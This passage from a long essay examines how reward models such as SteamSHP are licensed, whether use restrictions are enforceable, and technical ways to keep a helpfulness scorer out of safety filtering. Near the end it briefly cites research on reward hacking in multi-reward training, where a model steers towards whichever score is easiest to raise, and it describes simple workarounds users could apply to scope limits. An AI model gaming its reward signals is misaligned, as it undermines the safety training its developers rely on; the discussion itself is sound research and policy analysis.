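An application's code can have a different licence from the model it uses. Suppose a developer uses the MIT licence for a script that downloads a Llama model from Hugging Face. The MIT licence covers only the script, and anyone who runs it still gets the model under Meta's terms, so the two licences don't conflict.

This is probably the usual case in the audit, because the researchers found applications by searching for the name a program needs to download a model from Hugging Face.

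Jewitt and colleagues read the ML licences and found that they commonly require applications to include the original terms, even when the application's own code has a different licence. But it isn't clear that a script that only names a model triggers this requirement. Gemma's licence, for example, protects people who *receive* Gemma or a model derived from it. A company that ships an app containing the model has such recipients, but the author of the script arguably doesn't. The audit doesn't distinguish between these cases.

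The headline figure, that 35.5% of links conflict, depends heavily on this reading. It falls to 3.2% with a compatibility table from the European Commission and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reply, fairly, that those tables were made without ML licences in mind. But removing the conflicts that start from a model with an ML licence leaves about 17,900 of the 128,568, or 4.9% of all links. The 35.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers have broken a licence.

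The audit is better evidence that information gets lost. ScanCode can recognise several licences in one repository, so developers could have kept MIT for the code and added a file with the model's terms, but almost none did. Some may have linked to the terms in a README, which the audit wouldn't have counted. Where they didn't, someone who finds the application sees "MIT" and no sign that the model inside it has limits on use, even if those limits still apply in law.

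### Two later audits

The group next audited the terms that are easiest to comply with. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow any use, but anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, model and application each had one of three common permissive licences. The researchers counted a licence text as present if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it.

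The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models, but only 8% of the applications. GitHub users usually add a licence file, while Hugging Face users choose a label. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the datasets without the text, has only an MIT label, so downstream users have no licence text to pass on.

The researchers then searched for the notice in applications that used the few models with both the text and a notice, and found it in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). The search ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required the exact wording, so it would have missed developers who credited the model in other words. Developers whose applications only download the model may also have had no duty to reproduce the notice. Still, if developers rarely carry over a notice that licences require when a model is redistributed, they probably carry over advice even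 less often.

In *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues used the same kind of code search and licence scan to measure how licence categories change along 232,270 whole chains. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three links had no declared licence, which leaves all rights with the creator by default. Some of these gaps are hard to see from further down the chain. One popular model for comparing sentences has an Apache 2.0 label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms. The researchers found 1,656 applications that use it.

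Where the dataset, model and application all had a licence, permissive terms lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations lasted in fewer than 7%. Much of that gap again reflects how common permissive licences are, so it is more informative to look at where terms disappear. ML licences survived 55.8% of steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% from model to application. Of the 321 licensed applications that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 didn't include StarCoder's licence category.

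The 4.2% is about ten times the 0.4% in the 2025 audit. Unlike the earlier sample, the later one includes only models that declare their training data, but Jewitt and colleagues don't explain the gap. By either figure, an application's licence almost never shows that the model inside has a use restriction.

On Hugging Face, 7.1% of models declare their training data, and the developers of those models may be more or less careful than most. All three audits also over-represent popular models and cover only public code on GitHub, so they don't show what companies do in private. The labels can also be wrong, because publishers on Hugging Face choose their own and nobody has to check them.

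Neither these audits nor the study of model families reports separate results for reward models. The FsfairX family shows that licence drift happens among reward models, but not how often.

The audits of licence categories would also miss the loss of a warning like Stanford NLP's. Suppose a developer builds SteamSHP into a tool for detecting toxic comments and releases the tool under the MIT licence. The audits would count the terms as preserved, because SteamSHP's Apache 2.0 licence and the tool's MIT licence are both permissive. But Stanford NLP advises against this use, and the people who install the tool may never see the warning.

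## Whether a licence can make the restriction binding

Stanford NLP tells people not to use SteamSHP to detect toxicity, but it releases the model under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits any use. A company that ignores the advice and uses SteamSHP as a toxicity filter therefore doesn't breach the licence.

Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives everyone permission to copy, modify and distribute the work, without tying this to a purpose. The conditions in Section 4, such as keeping copyright notices, apply only to people who pass the work on. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, this leaves no legal room for limits on use, and the licence will often override a usage policy published alongside it. The licence comes closest to addressing suitability in its disclaimer of warranties, which makes each user "solely responsible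 for determining the appropriateness of using" the work.

A court would probably read the warning as advice rather than as a licence term, because "should not be used" is how people phrase advice and the licence label refers to a standard text with no such limit. Stanford could try arguing that the warning is a term, since Stanford NLP's repository for the larger SteamSHP has no separate licence file and the label and the warning both come from the README.

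The warning could still matter if a forum used SteamSHP as its only filter and someone sued over abuse that got through. It would help show that the forum should have known not to rely on the model alone. Stanford would face less legal risk. The law firm Reed Smith writes in *Who's Liable if Your AI Model Generates Infringing Content*, a note on copyright risk, that licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 "typically disclaim everything".

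### Harmful purposes and unsuitable uses

A publisher who wants a binding limit needs a different licence, and most of those available ban harmful purposes. Such a ban may not apply to someone who uses a helpfulness scorer as a safety filter, since that person usually means well and has picked the wrong tool.

| Licence | Limit on use | What the limit targets |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | None | Nothing |
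| Creative Commons non-commercial | No commercial use | Commerce, whatever the task |
| Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) | A list of banned uses | Mostly harmful purposes, sometimes medical advice |
| Llama terms | An acceptable use policy | Mostly harmful purposes, also unlicensed professional practice |
| Gemma terms | A prohibited use policy | Mostly harmful content and conduct |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement (2026) | Apparently none | Mainly how people redistribute the model |

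A non-commercial licence does not make a scope restriction binding, because it restricts commercial use rather than particular tasks. FsfairX has such a licence, so a company may not use it even for RLHF, the use its publisher recommends. But a charity could use it to screen messages from vulnerable people without breaching the licence.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) come closer to making a scope restriction binding. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed putting limits on how a model is used into its licence so that they would be legally enforceable. The licence for the language model BLOOM, for example, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". That clause does not cover a website that installs a bad filter to reduce harassment.

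*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that builds such licences from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. People used it to make 308 licences in 14 months. The most popular clauses concerned deliberate deception, breaking the law and spreading malware, which again are things a well-meaning filter-builder doesn't do.

One useful exception is the clause in Stable Diffusion's RAIL licence that forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Giving medical advice isn't a harmful purpose, so the ban is probably there because an image generator would do it badly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, argue that licences need standard wording but accept that fields such as medicine may need their own clauses. The same reasoning could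 support a clause about toxicity detection.

Reward models often inherit the Llama or Gemma terms from the language models they are built on. NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B-Reward, for example, comes with Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans promoting or facilitating harassment and the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law. Google's policy for Gemma bans the "generation of content that may harm or promote the harm of individuals". Both companies wrote these rules with text generators in mind. A reward model generates no content, and it would be hard to argue that a filter "facilitates" harassment whenever it misses an insult.

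NVIDIA's terms seem to have become looser. The older NVIDIA Open Model License, which applies to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, requires use to be consistent with NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI terms". That requirement is too general to settle whether a developer may use a helpfulness score to screen for abuse. NVIDIA (2026) describes the works covered by its current Open Model Agreement, dated 2 April 2026, as "intended to be used permissively". A December 2025 licence from NVIDIA (2025) has the same opening, and ScanCode, a licence-recognition tool, classifies it as permissive.

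Some NVIDIA licences also protect safety features. The Models Community License of April 2025, for example, forbids users to bypass or weaken a model's guardrails. Such a clause would bar someone from removing a filter, but it doesn't affect how well the filter works.

### A clause for unsuitable use

None of these licences clearly covers a poor filter built in good faith. A clause written for the purpose might read:

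> You may not rely on the Model's scores to judge whether text is harmful when you decide what to show people, what to train a model on, or what to claim about a system's safety. You may study how well the scores work for these tasks. This restriction does not apply to a modified version that you have trained on judgements of harm and tested for the task.

The clause doesn't mention intentions, so a user can breach it even with good ones. The second sentence protects researchers. Without it, Lambert and colleagues could have breached the licence by running SteamSHP on RewardBench's safety section. The third sentence is there because a scorer retrained on harm labels may no longer have the original's weakness.

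A gardening forum would breach the licence if it tried to keep out abuse by hiding every comment that SteamSHP scores below 0.85. It would comply if it removed abuse with a guard model and used SteamSHP only to put the most useful replies at the top.

The clause is harder to apply if the forum sends low-scoring comments to a human moderator, who reads each one and decides what to do with it. The moderator isn't relying on the score, but nobody reads the high-scoring comments, so for those the score alone determines the outcome. On a strict reading, the clause forbids this too. A publisher who wanted to allow it would have to add an exception, perhaps for forums that also check a random sample of high-scoring comments.

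In the second test case, a company that makes a cooking assistant deletes the lowest-scoring tenth of its training examples to improve the advice, which is allowed. If its marketing department then describes the data as "safety-filtered", the company breaches the clause even though its code hasn't changed, because it is now relying on the scores for a claim about safety.

Privately deleting the same examples to remove abuse would also breach the clause, but this would be hard to prove, so the clause is much easier to enforce against public claims than against private filtering.

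Stanford could not add the clause to copies of SteamSHP already in circulation, because Apache 2.0 grants permission irrevocably. It could add the clause to a new model, since the Apache licence on the underlying FLAN-T5 model would let Stanford set its own terms for its modifications. Anyone who disliked the new terms could keep using the old SteamSHP.

### Whether a court would enforce it

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce most restrictions of this kind. Their analysis mainly covers US law.

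A software licence usually gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, the licence gives permission on certain conditions, and a user who breaks those conditions loses the permission. This works only if the publisher has a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley think that model weights probably don't qualify. US copyright requires a human author, while an automated training process sets the weights. Copyright also doesn't cover methods of operation, and weights are arguably a method of operation.

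Stanford's researchers made choices when training SteamSHP, such as using 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples and, for the Reddit data, keeping only comparisons where the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score. But they didn't choose the values of the model's 780 million weights. Henderson and Lemley say that deliberate filtering decisions might earn a dataset some copyright protection as a compilation. That protection would extend to the model only if the model were substantially similar to the data, which they expect to be rare. The code that runs a model is easier to protect, but SteamSHP runs on a general-purpose library that Stanford doesn't own.

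The draft clause might fail even if the copyright is valid. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the copyright permission itself, from covenants, which are separate promises enforceable only under contract law. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence rule infringes copyright only if the rule is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. The rule in that case, a ban on bots in the game World of Warcraft, had no such connection. A ban on using a scorer as a filter looks much the same, since it governs what people do with the model once they have it.

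That leaves contract law, which requires some form of agreement. US courts generally enforce terms that people click to accept, and are sceptical of terms that are only linked. Meta and Stability AI now require a click to download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages. SteamSHP's sample code downloads the model without asking the user to agree to anything. This doesn't matter for Apache 2.0, because a licence that only gives permission doesn't need the user's consent. But a publisher who added the draft clause would also need to add a click.

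A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the model from a third party's copy may not have agreed to any terms. This can easily happen with the unofficial copy of ArmoRM, which states none.

Federal copyright law can override a contract too, if the contract tries to recreate rights that copyright law withholds (a doctrine called pre-emption). The courts disagree about when this happens:

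- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of phone listings, reasoning that a contract between two parties is different from a copyright. This is good news for publishers of non-commercial reward models.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit threw out a contract claim by a lyrics website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions. The site didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that it was in effect asserting control over copying.
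- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected claims against a company that had collected public posts from X. He wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system".

Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on building competing models are the most likely to fail. Starling RM 34B carries a condition of this kind, which forbids using its dataset to compete with OpenAI. Henderson and Lemley consider responsible-use terms more likely to succeed, especially specific ones that have little to do with copying.

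By that standard the draft clause does fairly well, because it names one task and does not mention copying. Licence drafters face a trade-off. A term closely tied to copying is easier to enforce through copyright but more exposed to pre-emption as a contract, while the reverse is true of a term about use. If weights have no copyright, a term about use is more likely to be enforceable.

The licence is weaker on remedies. Even if Stanford proved that the gardening forum had agreed to the clause and broken it, Stanford could expect little in damages because it would have lost no money. The people harmed would be the forum's users, who aren't parties to the licence. A court might order the forum to stop, but Stanford would first have to find out about the filter and decide it was worth suing over.

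Recent European rulings on whether a model contains other people's work haven't settled who owns the model's weights. In a case brought by the music rights group GEMA, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, though the ruling was not final when The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* appeared. The UK High Court, by contrast, held in Getty's case against Stability AI that the weights were not "infringing copies", as IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies* reports. Neither ruling gives a developer copyright in the weights, and the Munich approach may even favour the owners of training data over the developer.

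### The record so far, and the case for trying

Meta has come closest to enforcing control over open weights. In 2023 it sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, then gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. That dispute was about who could have the model rather than how they used it. When Henderson and Lemley published their article, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, and no such case appears to have become public by late 2026.

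Two disputes in March 2026 were about credit. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a guide on a minor legal website, reports that the coding company Cursor released a feature built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without naming the model, and that the Japanese company Rakuten removed the MIT licence file from a product based on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders can detect a missing credit by examining the product, but they can rarely examine a private filter.

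McDuff and colleagues, who defend use-restricting licences, acknowledge that courts haven't tested the clauses and that tools for checking compliance are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find code that loads a model but are much less able to identify what the model is for. McDuff and colleagues want better tools, including ways for the public to report violations and for publishers to trace a model or its output.

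They also point to how many publishers use these licences. Of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, about 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those, or roughly 79,000, used one with limits on behaviour. (The 12.1% must be a share of licensed models, because the figure for open-source licences is 61.5% and only 38% of all models had any licence.) The group's earlier research had put the share at over 20% around the end of 2023, so these licences may be losing share to permissive ones even as their number grows. Adoption figures also reflect only what publishers want, and Jewitt and colleagues' audits suggest that few applications pass the terms on.

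A better argument is that a licence can work without a lawsuit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes making users acknowledge a model's safety information before they download it, and relying on reputation and community reports as well as courts. Henderson and Lemley concede that companies may obey a term that might not hold up in court just to avoid an expensive case. But they worry that such terms deter honest researchers while doing little to stop people with bad intentions.

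That worry is less serious for helpfulness scorers, because the people most likely to misuse one have good intentions and only need to learn that the scorer is wrong for the job. A company's lawyers check licences, though they may never open a model card. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the licence is often the first legal issue that organisations face when they consider a model with downloadable weights. A clause in the licence could therefore prevent some bad filters even if no court would enforce it.

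*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* includes a revised version of Apache 2.0 that replaces the copyright notice with the model card and attaches a use policy. A publisher who wanted a milder licence could adopt only the first change. People who pass the model on would then have to include the card, with its warning, but could use the model as they liked.

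In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, by contrast, the legal scholars Newman and Sawicki (2026) call for voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Under such rules, a publisher would have to be more careful about including a clause only as a deterrent.

### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that discriminate against "fields of endeavor". Toxicity detection is a field of endeavour, so a licence with the draft clause would not be open source under that definition, even if the clause is sensible. The free-software movement has a similar principle, that anyone may run a program for any purpose.

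The principle is useful because a developer who sees "Apache 2.0" knows what it allows without rereading it, and doesn't have to guess how a publisher will interpret words like "harmful" or "rely". It also prevents publishers from turning their current opinions into lasting prohibitions. Henderson and Lemley give blanket bans on medical diagnosis as an example of a restriction that could itself do harm. A ban on toxicity detection could also become unjustified if someone found a sound way to combine helpfulness scores with other signals. The draft clause allows research on this, but a company that wanted to use the result might need the publisher's permission.

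McDuff and colleagues don't dispute that use restrictions conflict with these freedoms, but present the restrictions as an option for publishers who value control more. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on how far rules written for source code should apply to weights.

Incompatible terms also make work harder for developers who comply with them. The GPL, a widely used open-source licence, forbids adding restrictions to works based on GPL material, so a developer can't simply merge such material with a model under RAIL terms. DeepSeek's distilled models are covered by both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they build on, so users have to check both. The Allen Institute for AI first released its Dolma training dataset under a licence with use restrictions, then switched to a permissive one, which allowed it to release its OLMo language models under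 Apache 2.0.

Reward models are especially exposed to this problem because developers use them to build other things. If a reward model's licence restricted its use, a developer who trained a chatbot with it would want to know whether the restriction also covered the chatbot. The draft clause avoids that question by restricting only reliance on the scores. A broader clause covering "derivatives" might leave it open, and cautious companies would probably choose another reward model.

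European law adds a small incentive to keep licences open. The EU's AI Act exempts general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they have a free and open-source licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, licences that allow only research or non-commercial use do not qualify. A ban on one unsuitable task is much narrower, so regulators might treat it more leniently. The exemption hardly matters for SteamSHP, because a small model that picks between two replies is very unlikely to count as general-purpose.

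## Technical ways to keep a scorer within its scope

A publisher who can't rely on a licence can try to build the scope limit into the model or into how people access it. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and change the code that came with it, so a limit built into the weights or enforced on the publisher's servers is stronger than one in the sample code.

### Comparisons instead of scores

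One option is to release a model that can only compare responses. The user supplies a prompt and two responses, and the model picks the better one, so it can't directly filter single comments. SteamSHP works this way, but Stanford NLP undoes the protection on the model card, where it explains how to score a single response by entering a full stop as the other one.

Honest users would lose less than one might expect. Best-of-n selection only needs to know which response is best, and RLHF can run on comparisons too. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a chatbot this way. For each response, the training method needs to know how much better it is than the others to the same prompt:

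Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)), summed over all j ≠ i

Here K is the number of responses to prompt x, and Aᵢ is the advantage of response yᵢ. Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so a model that estimates those differences directly can replace a scorer. Naming the better response isn't enough, because training also uses the size of the difference. With comparisons alone, the chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 24.5% to 28.1%.

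The main drawback of comparing responses in pairs is the extra computation. For four responses to a prompt, a model that scores each response separately runs four times, while Xu and colleagues ran their model on all 12 ordered pairs. Both responses in a pair also have to fit into one input. SteamSHP accepts 512 tokens, and Stanford NLP left out about 10% of its test examples because they were still too long after trimming.

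The design still applies after the weights are released, but a user can get round it with a line of text. A stock refusal in the second slot would work better than a full stop, and it would also remove the prompt offset, since both responses answer the same prompt. But it wouldn't remove the preference for compliance, so a filter built this way on SteamSHP would still pass nearly every dangerous answer.

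A publisher who wants to keep single scores could instead make a fixed cut-off unreliable by adding a large random offset computed from the text of the prompt. Responses to the same prompt would keep their ranking, but honest users could no longer compare scores across prompts. In the earlier example of a scorer with a constant 2-point gap, offsets with a standard deviation of 10 would cut the share of harmful responses caught to about 7%, and a developer would probably notice this in the first test. A determined user could delete the offset from the code, or cancel it by subtracting the score of a stock refusal for the same prompt. No publisher appears to have tried this method.

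### Declining to judge unfamiliar text

A scorer could also abstain, returning no score when a prompt is too unlike its training data. SteamSHP was trained on cooking tips and legal advice, so a request for bomb-making instructions should differ noticeably from its training data, but it is hard to measure how much a prompt differs.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tried a simple measure on version 2 of OpenAssistant's reward model. They computed an "energy" from the scores of two responses to a prompt:

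E = −log(exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁))

High energy is supposed to indicate unfamiliar text. One test of this used English summaries that resembled the training data, with the prompts, the responses or both translated into French, Spanish and German. When only the prompts were translated, an unfamiliar example had higher energy than a familiar one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the test's error measure is defined in the usual way, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar examples would also accept 71.5% of those with translated prompts.

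Abstaining would have been the wrong decision for many of these prompts. The scorer's accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 70.3% when the prompts were in another language, so people working in French would have lost a usable scorer.

The energy also depends on the arbitrary prompt offset c(x). Adding c(x) to both scores lowers the energy by c(x), so two reward models that fit the training data equally well can differ on which prompts are unfamiliar. In the earlier table of invented scores, the first model gives the question about breaking into an email account an energy of −3.3 and the video-game question −0.8, so the video-game question looks less familiar. The second model gives them −0.3 and −1.8, so the email question looks less familiar.

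Xu and colleagues make the same objection to measuring uncertainty for single scores in general, which is why they measured it for comparisons. Their model computes

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

The vector φ is the network's representation of the prompt and both responses. The matrix Σ comes from the training data and makes the product small when a comparison resembles many training examples, and λ is a scaling constant. So u is close to 1 for familiar comparisons and grows as they become less like the training data. Adding this to an 8-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on RewardBench only slightly, from 87.7% to 87.3%.

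They sent comparisons with a high uncertainty u to a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, instead of abstaining. Sending 42.5% of RewardBench's comparisons raised overall accuracy to 91.6%, against 89.1% when they chose the same number at random. But on the safety section, accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random selection reached 91.6%. That last figure was partly luck, since DeepSeek-R1 got only 91.1% when it judged every comparison. On RM-Bench's safety prompts, selection by uncertainty did better than random selection, 92.7% against 91.6%.

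The gains on safety were small either way, probably because the model was rarely uncertain about its safety mistakes. Most of the improvement came in other subjects, such as reasoning, where accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Abstention would be a poor safeguard for a helpfulness scorer if it, too, is rarely uncertain about its safety mistakes. That may well be the case, since Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models so consistently preferred dangerous answers.

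Another common approach trains several scorers and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods of this kind. They report a range, r ± βu, where u is the spread of the scores and β sets how cautious to be. A system could abstain whenever the ranges for two responses overlap. Here too the scorers may disagree only because their offsets differ, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. A score of zero then means roughly "average for this prompt" and does not show that a response is safe. *RewardUQ* found that no method was consistently best and that larger models tended to be overconfident.

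Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, built a scorer that outputs a mean and a spread for each response. A response counts as uncertain if its range of likely scores overlaps heavily with those of other responses. They found higher uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, but didn't test harmful prompts. The formula could work badly on those, because an unusually high score overlaps little with others. A dangerous answer that a helpfulness scorer rated very highly would therefore count as certain.

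Once a model is released, abstention can't withhold the score from someone who wants it, because the network still computes the score and the user only has to print it. The most reliable trigger for abstention would be a classifier that recognises harmful prompts, but a publisher who had a good one could just release it as a guard model.

### Training a scorer to fail outside its domain

Non-transferable learning puts the limit in the weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, introduced it as a way to make a model work well on authorised data and badly on everything else. They give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system for adults and wants it to fail for teenagers. Training minimises

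L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis), with L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD)

L_S is the model's error on the authorised domain, and L_A is its error on the domain to block. The term containing L_A is subtracted, so training pushes L_S down and L_A up. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart the network's internal representations of the two domains are. Rewarding a large distance makes it harder to restore the blocked ability by retraining only the last layer. The constants α and α′ (both 0.1 in the experiments) scale the penalty, and the caps β and β′ (both 1.0) keep it from outweighing the main task. If the publisher has no data from the domain to block, a second network can generate substitutes by distorting the authorised data.

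Wang and colleagues tested non-transferable learning on images of digits and objects. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) lists 11 methods, ten for images, one for text and none for reward models. No test on a reward model appears to have been published.

The original loss would also be a mistake for a helpfulness scorer. Raising the error on harmful prompts as far as possible would train the scorer to prefer the wrong response every time, and a user could reverse that. A scorer is useless for comparing responses to harmful prompts only if its accuracy there is 50%. A better loss would therefore push the two scores together, for example

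L = L_BT + α · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))²

where L_BT is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on authorised prompts and the second term applies only to harmful ones. Hong and colleagues describe an image method called SOPHON that does something similar, by training a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the answers in the blocked domain.

If a scorer gave nearly equal scores to all replies to a harmful prompt, someone training a chatbot with it would get no signal on those prompts. That may be an improvement, since an ordinary helpfulness scorer rewards compliance there, but the developer would still need a separate safety score. The larger problem would be with legitimate prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds, because the scorer might stop working for them too. The limit would also leak information, because a user could submit two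 very different replies and treat nearly equal scores as a sign that the prompt was harmful.

Nobody could delete this measure from the code after release, but retraining might remove it. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) points out that earlier studies mostly tested models as released and neglected the effects of further training. Hong and colleagues report that later work broke the restriction with less than 10% of the *authorised* data, and that their own benchmark of five methods against 15 attacks confirmed that the protection is weak. A developer who fine-tuned the scorer on more cooking questions might therefore remove the limit by accident.

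### Gated and hosted access

A gated download requires people to identify themselves or accept terms before they get the weights. This lets the publisher show the warning to everyone who downloads them, though each person is delayed by a minute and gives up some privacy. The publisher can't see what people do with the weights afterwards.

Hosted access keeps the weights on the provider's servers. Customers send text and get scores back, so the provider sees every prompt and response. It doesn't see what customers do with the scores, though the pattern of requests gives some clues.

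| Use | What the provider sees | Can it identify the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Several responses to each prompt | Usually |
| RLHF | Groups of responses in very large numbers | Usually |
| Screening live replies | One response per prompt, in a steady stream | Often |
| Filtering training data for quality | Stored text sent in bulk | Not reliably |
| Filtering training data for abuse | Stored text sent in bulk | Not reliably |
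| Certifying a chatbot as safe | A batch of test prompts | Only if the customer publishes the result |

A provider could enforce a ranking-only rule by refusing requests with fewer than two responses and returning only the order of the responses. This would stop a careless user, but a determined one could include the same stock refusal as a response in every request. The provider could look for the repeated text, but not once the weights are public.

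Honest users would have to send private text to another company, pay for each request, and accept that the provider may change or withdraw the model. They may also need to score many responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta with about 10,000 steps, batches of 128 and four candidate responses at a time. If a batch means 128 prompts, that is about 5 million responses to score.

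Hosting a model can't keep it within its scope if people can also download the weights. NVIDIA's guard model *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* has been downloadable since November 2025 and available as a hosted service since January 2026, so a customer who disliked a rule on the service could run the same model themselves. Hosting SteamSHP wouldn't restrict its use either, because people already have copies under a licence that Stanford can't revoke.

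### Scoring helpfulness and safety separately

These measures are all meant to stop a helpfulness score from being used as a safety score. A developer can also supply a real safety score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Peking University researchers behind Beaver trained its reward and cost models separately. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harm. They also marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

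The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model C has two extra terms:

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

Here y_w is the *more harmful* response and y_l the less harmful one, and each s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The extra terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, which fixes the offset. Suppose the model assigns a cost of 2 to a harmful response and −1 to a harmless one, for a loss of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the gap unchanged, but the loss rises to 4.07 because the harmless response's cost is now above zero.

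The cost model has a natural cut-off at zero, which PKU-Alignment doesn't mention on the model card. The greeting in the card's sample code scores about −10.8, well on the harmless side. Even with this cut-off, the model isn't an accurate filter, because it errs heavily towards refusals on RewardBench.

Dai and colleagues trained the chatbot to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rises when the chatbot exceeds the limit and falls when it is well below it, so the developers don't have to guess a fixed weight. But an average can hide individual failures. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which would satisfy a limit of zero.

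*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5, in which two scorers rate each response separately from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 0 for severe or definite violations of the content policy, between 0 and 1 for borderline responses, and 1 for compliant ones. The helpfulness score h is higher for responses that do the task or offer a useful safe alternative. The reward is h × s.

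An example with invented scores shows the advantage over a weighted sum. A user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account.

| Response | h | s | 0.7h + 0.3s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 0.95 | 0 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Refusal with advice on recovering one's own account | 0.50 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.370 | 0.10 |

The instructions score higher under the weighted sum, while the refusal with advice scores higher under the product. With these weights, the sum ranks a clearly unsafe response above a safe one whenever its helpfulness score is more than about 0.43 higher. Giving safety more than half the weight would prevent this, but training with a sum can still go wrong. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed sum hides the separate signals and can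 steer a model towards whichever is easiest to raise. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that reducing the weight on less trusted scores delays such a collapse but does not prevent it. It proposes a gate, so that other scores count only when a trusted score is satisfied. The gate works only if the trusted score is hard to cheat.

Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) isn't a complete safeguard either. A borderline response with h = 1 and s = 0.6 would beat the refusal with advice. Using raw helpfulness scores from a released reward model can also make an unsafe response win, because many of those scores are negative. If the instructions have h = 2 and s = 0, and the refusal has h = −3 and s = 1, the products are 0 and −3, so the instructions win. A developer has to convert the helpfulness scores to a scale from 0 to 1 before multiplying.

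Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could be innocent or harmful, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. The new training also changed the example answers the model learned from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

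Meta's experience suggests that cleaning the training data is no substitute for a second scorer. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which chatbot replies users would give a heart emoji. It sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they left the bias in and relied on a separate safety reward model. Even then, safety scores fell somewhat when they gave the emoji score any weight.

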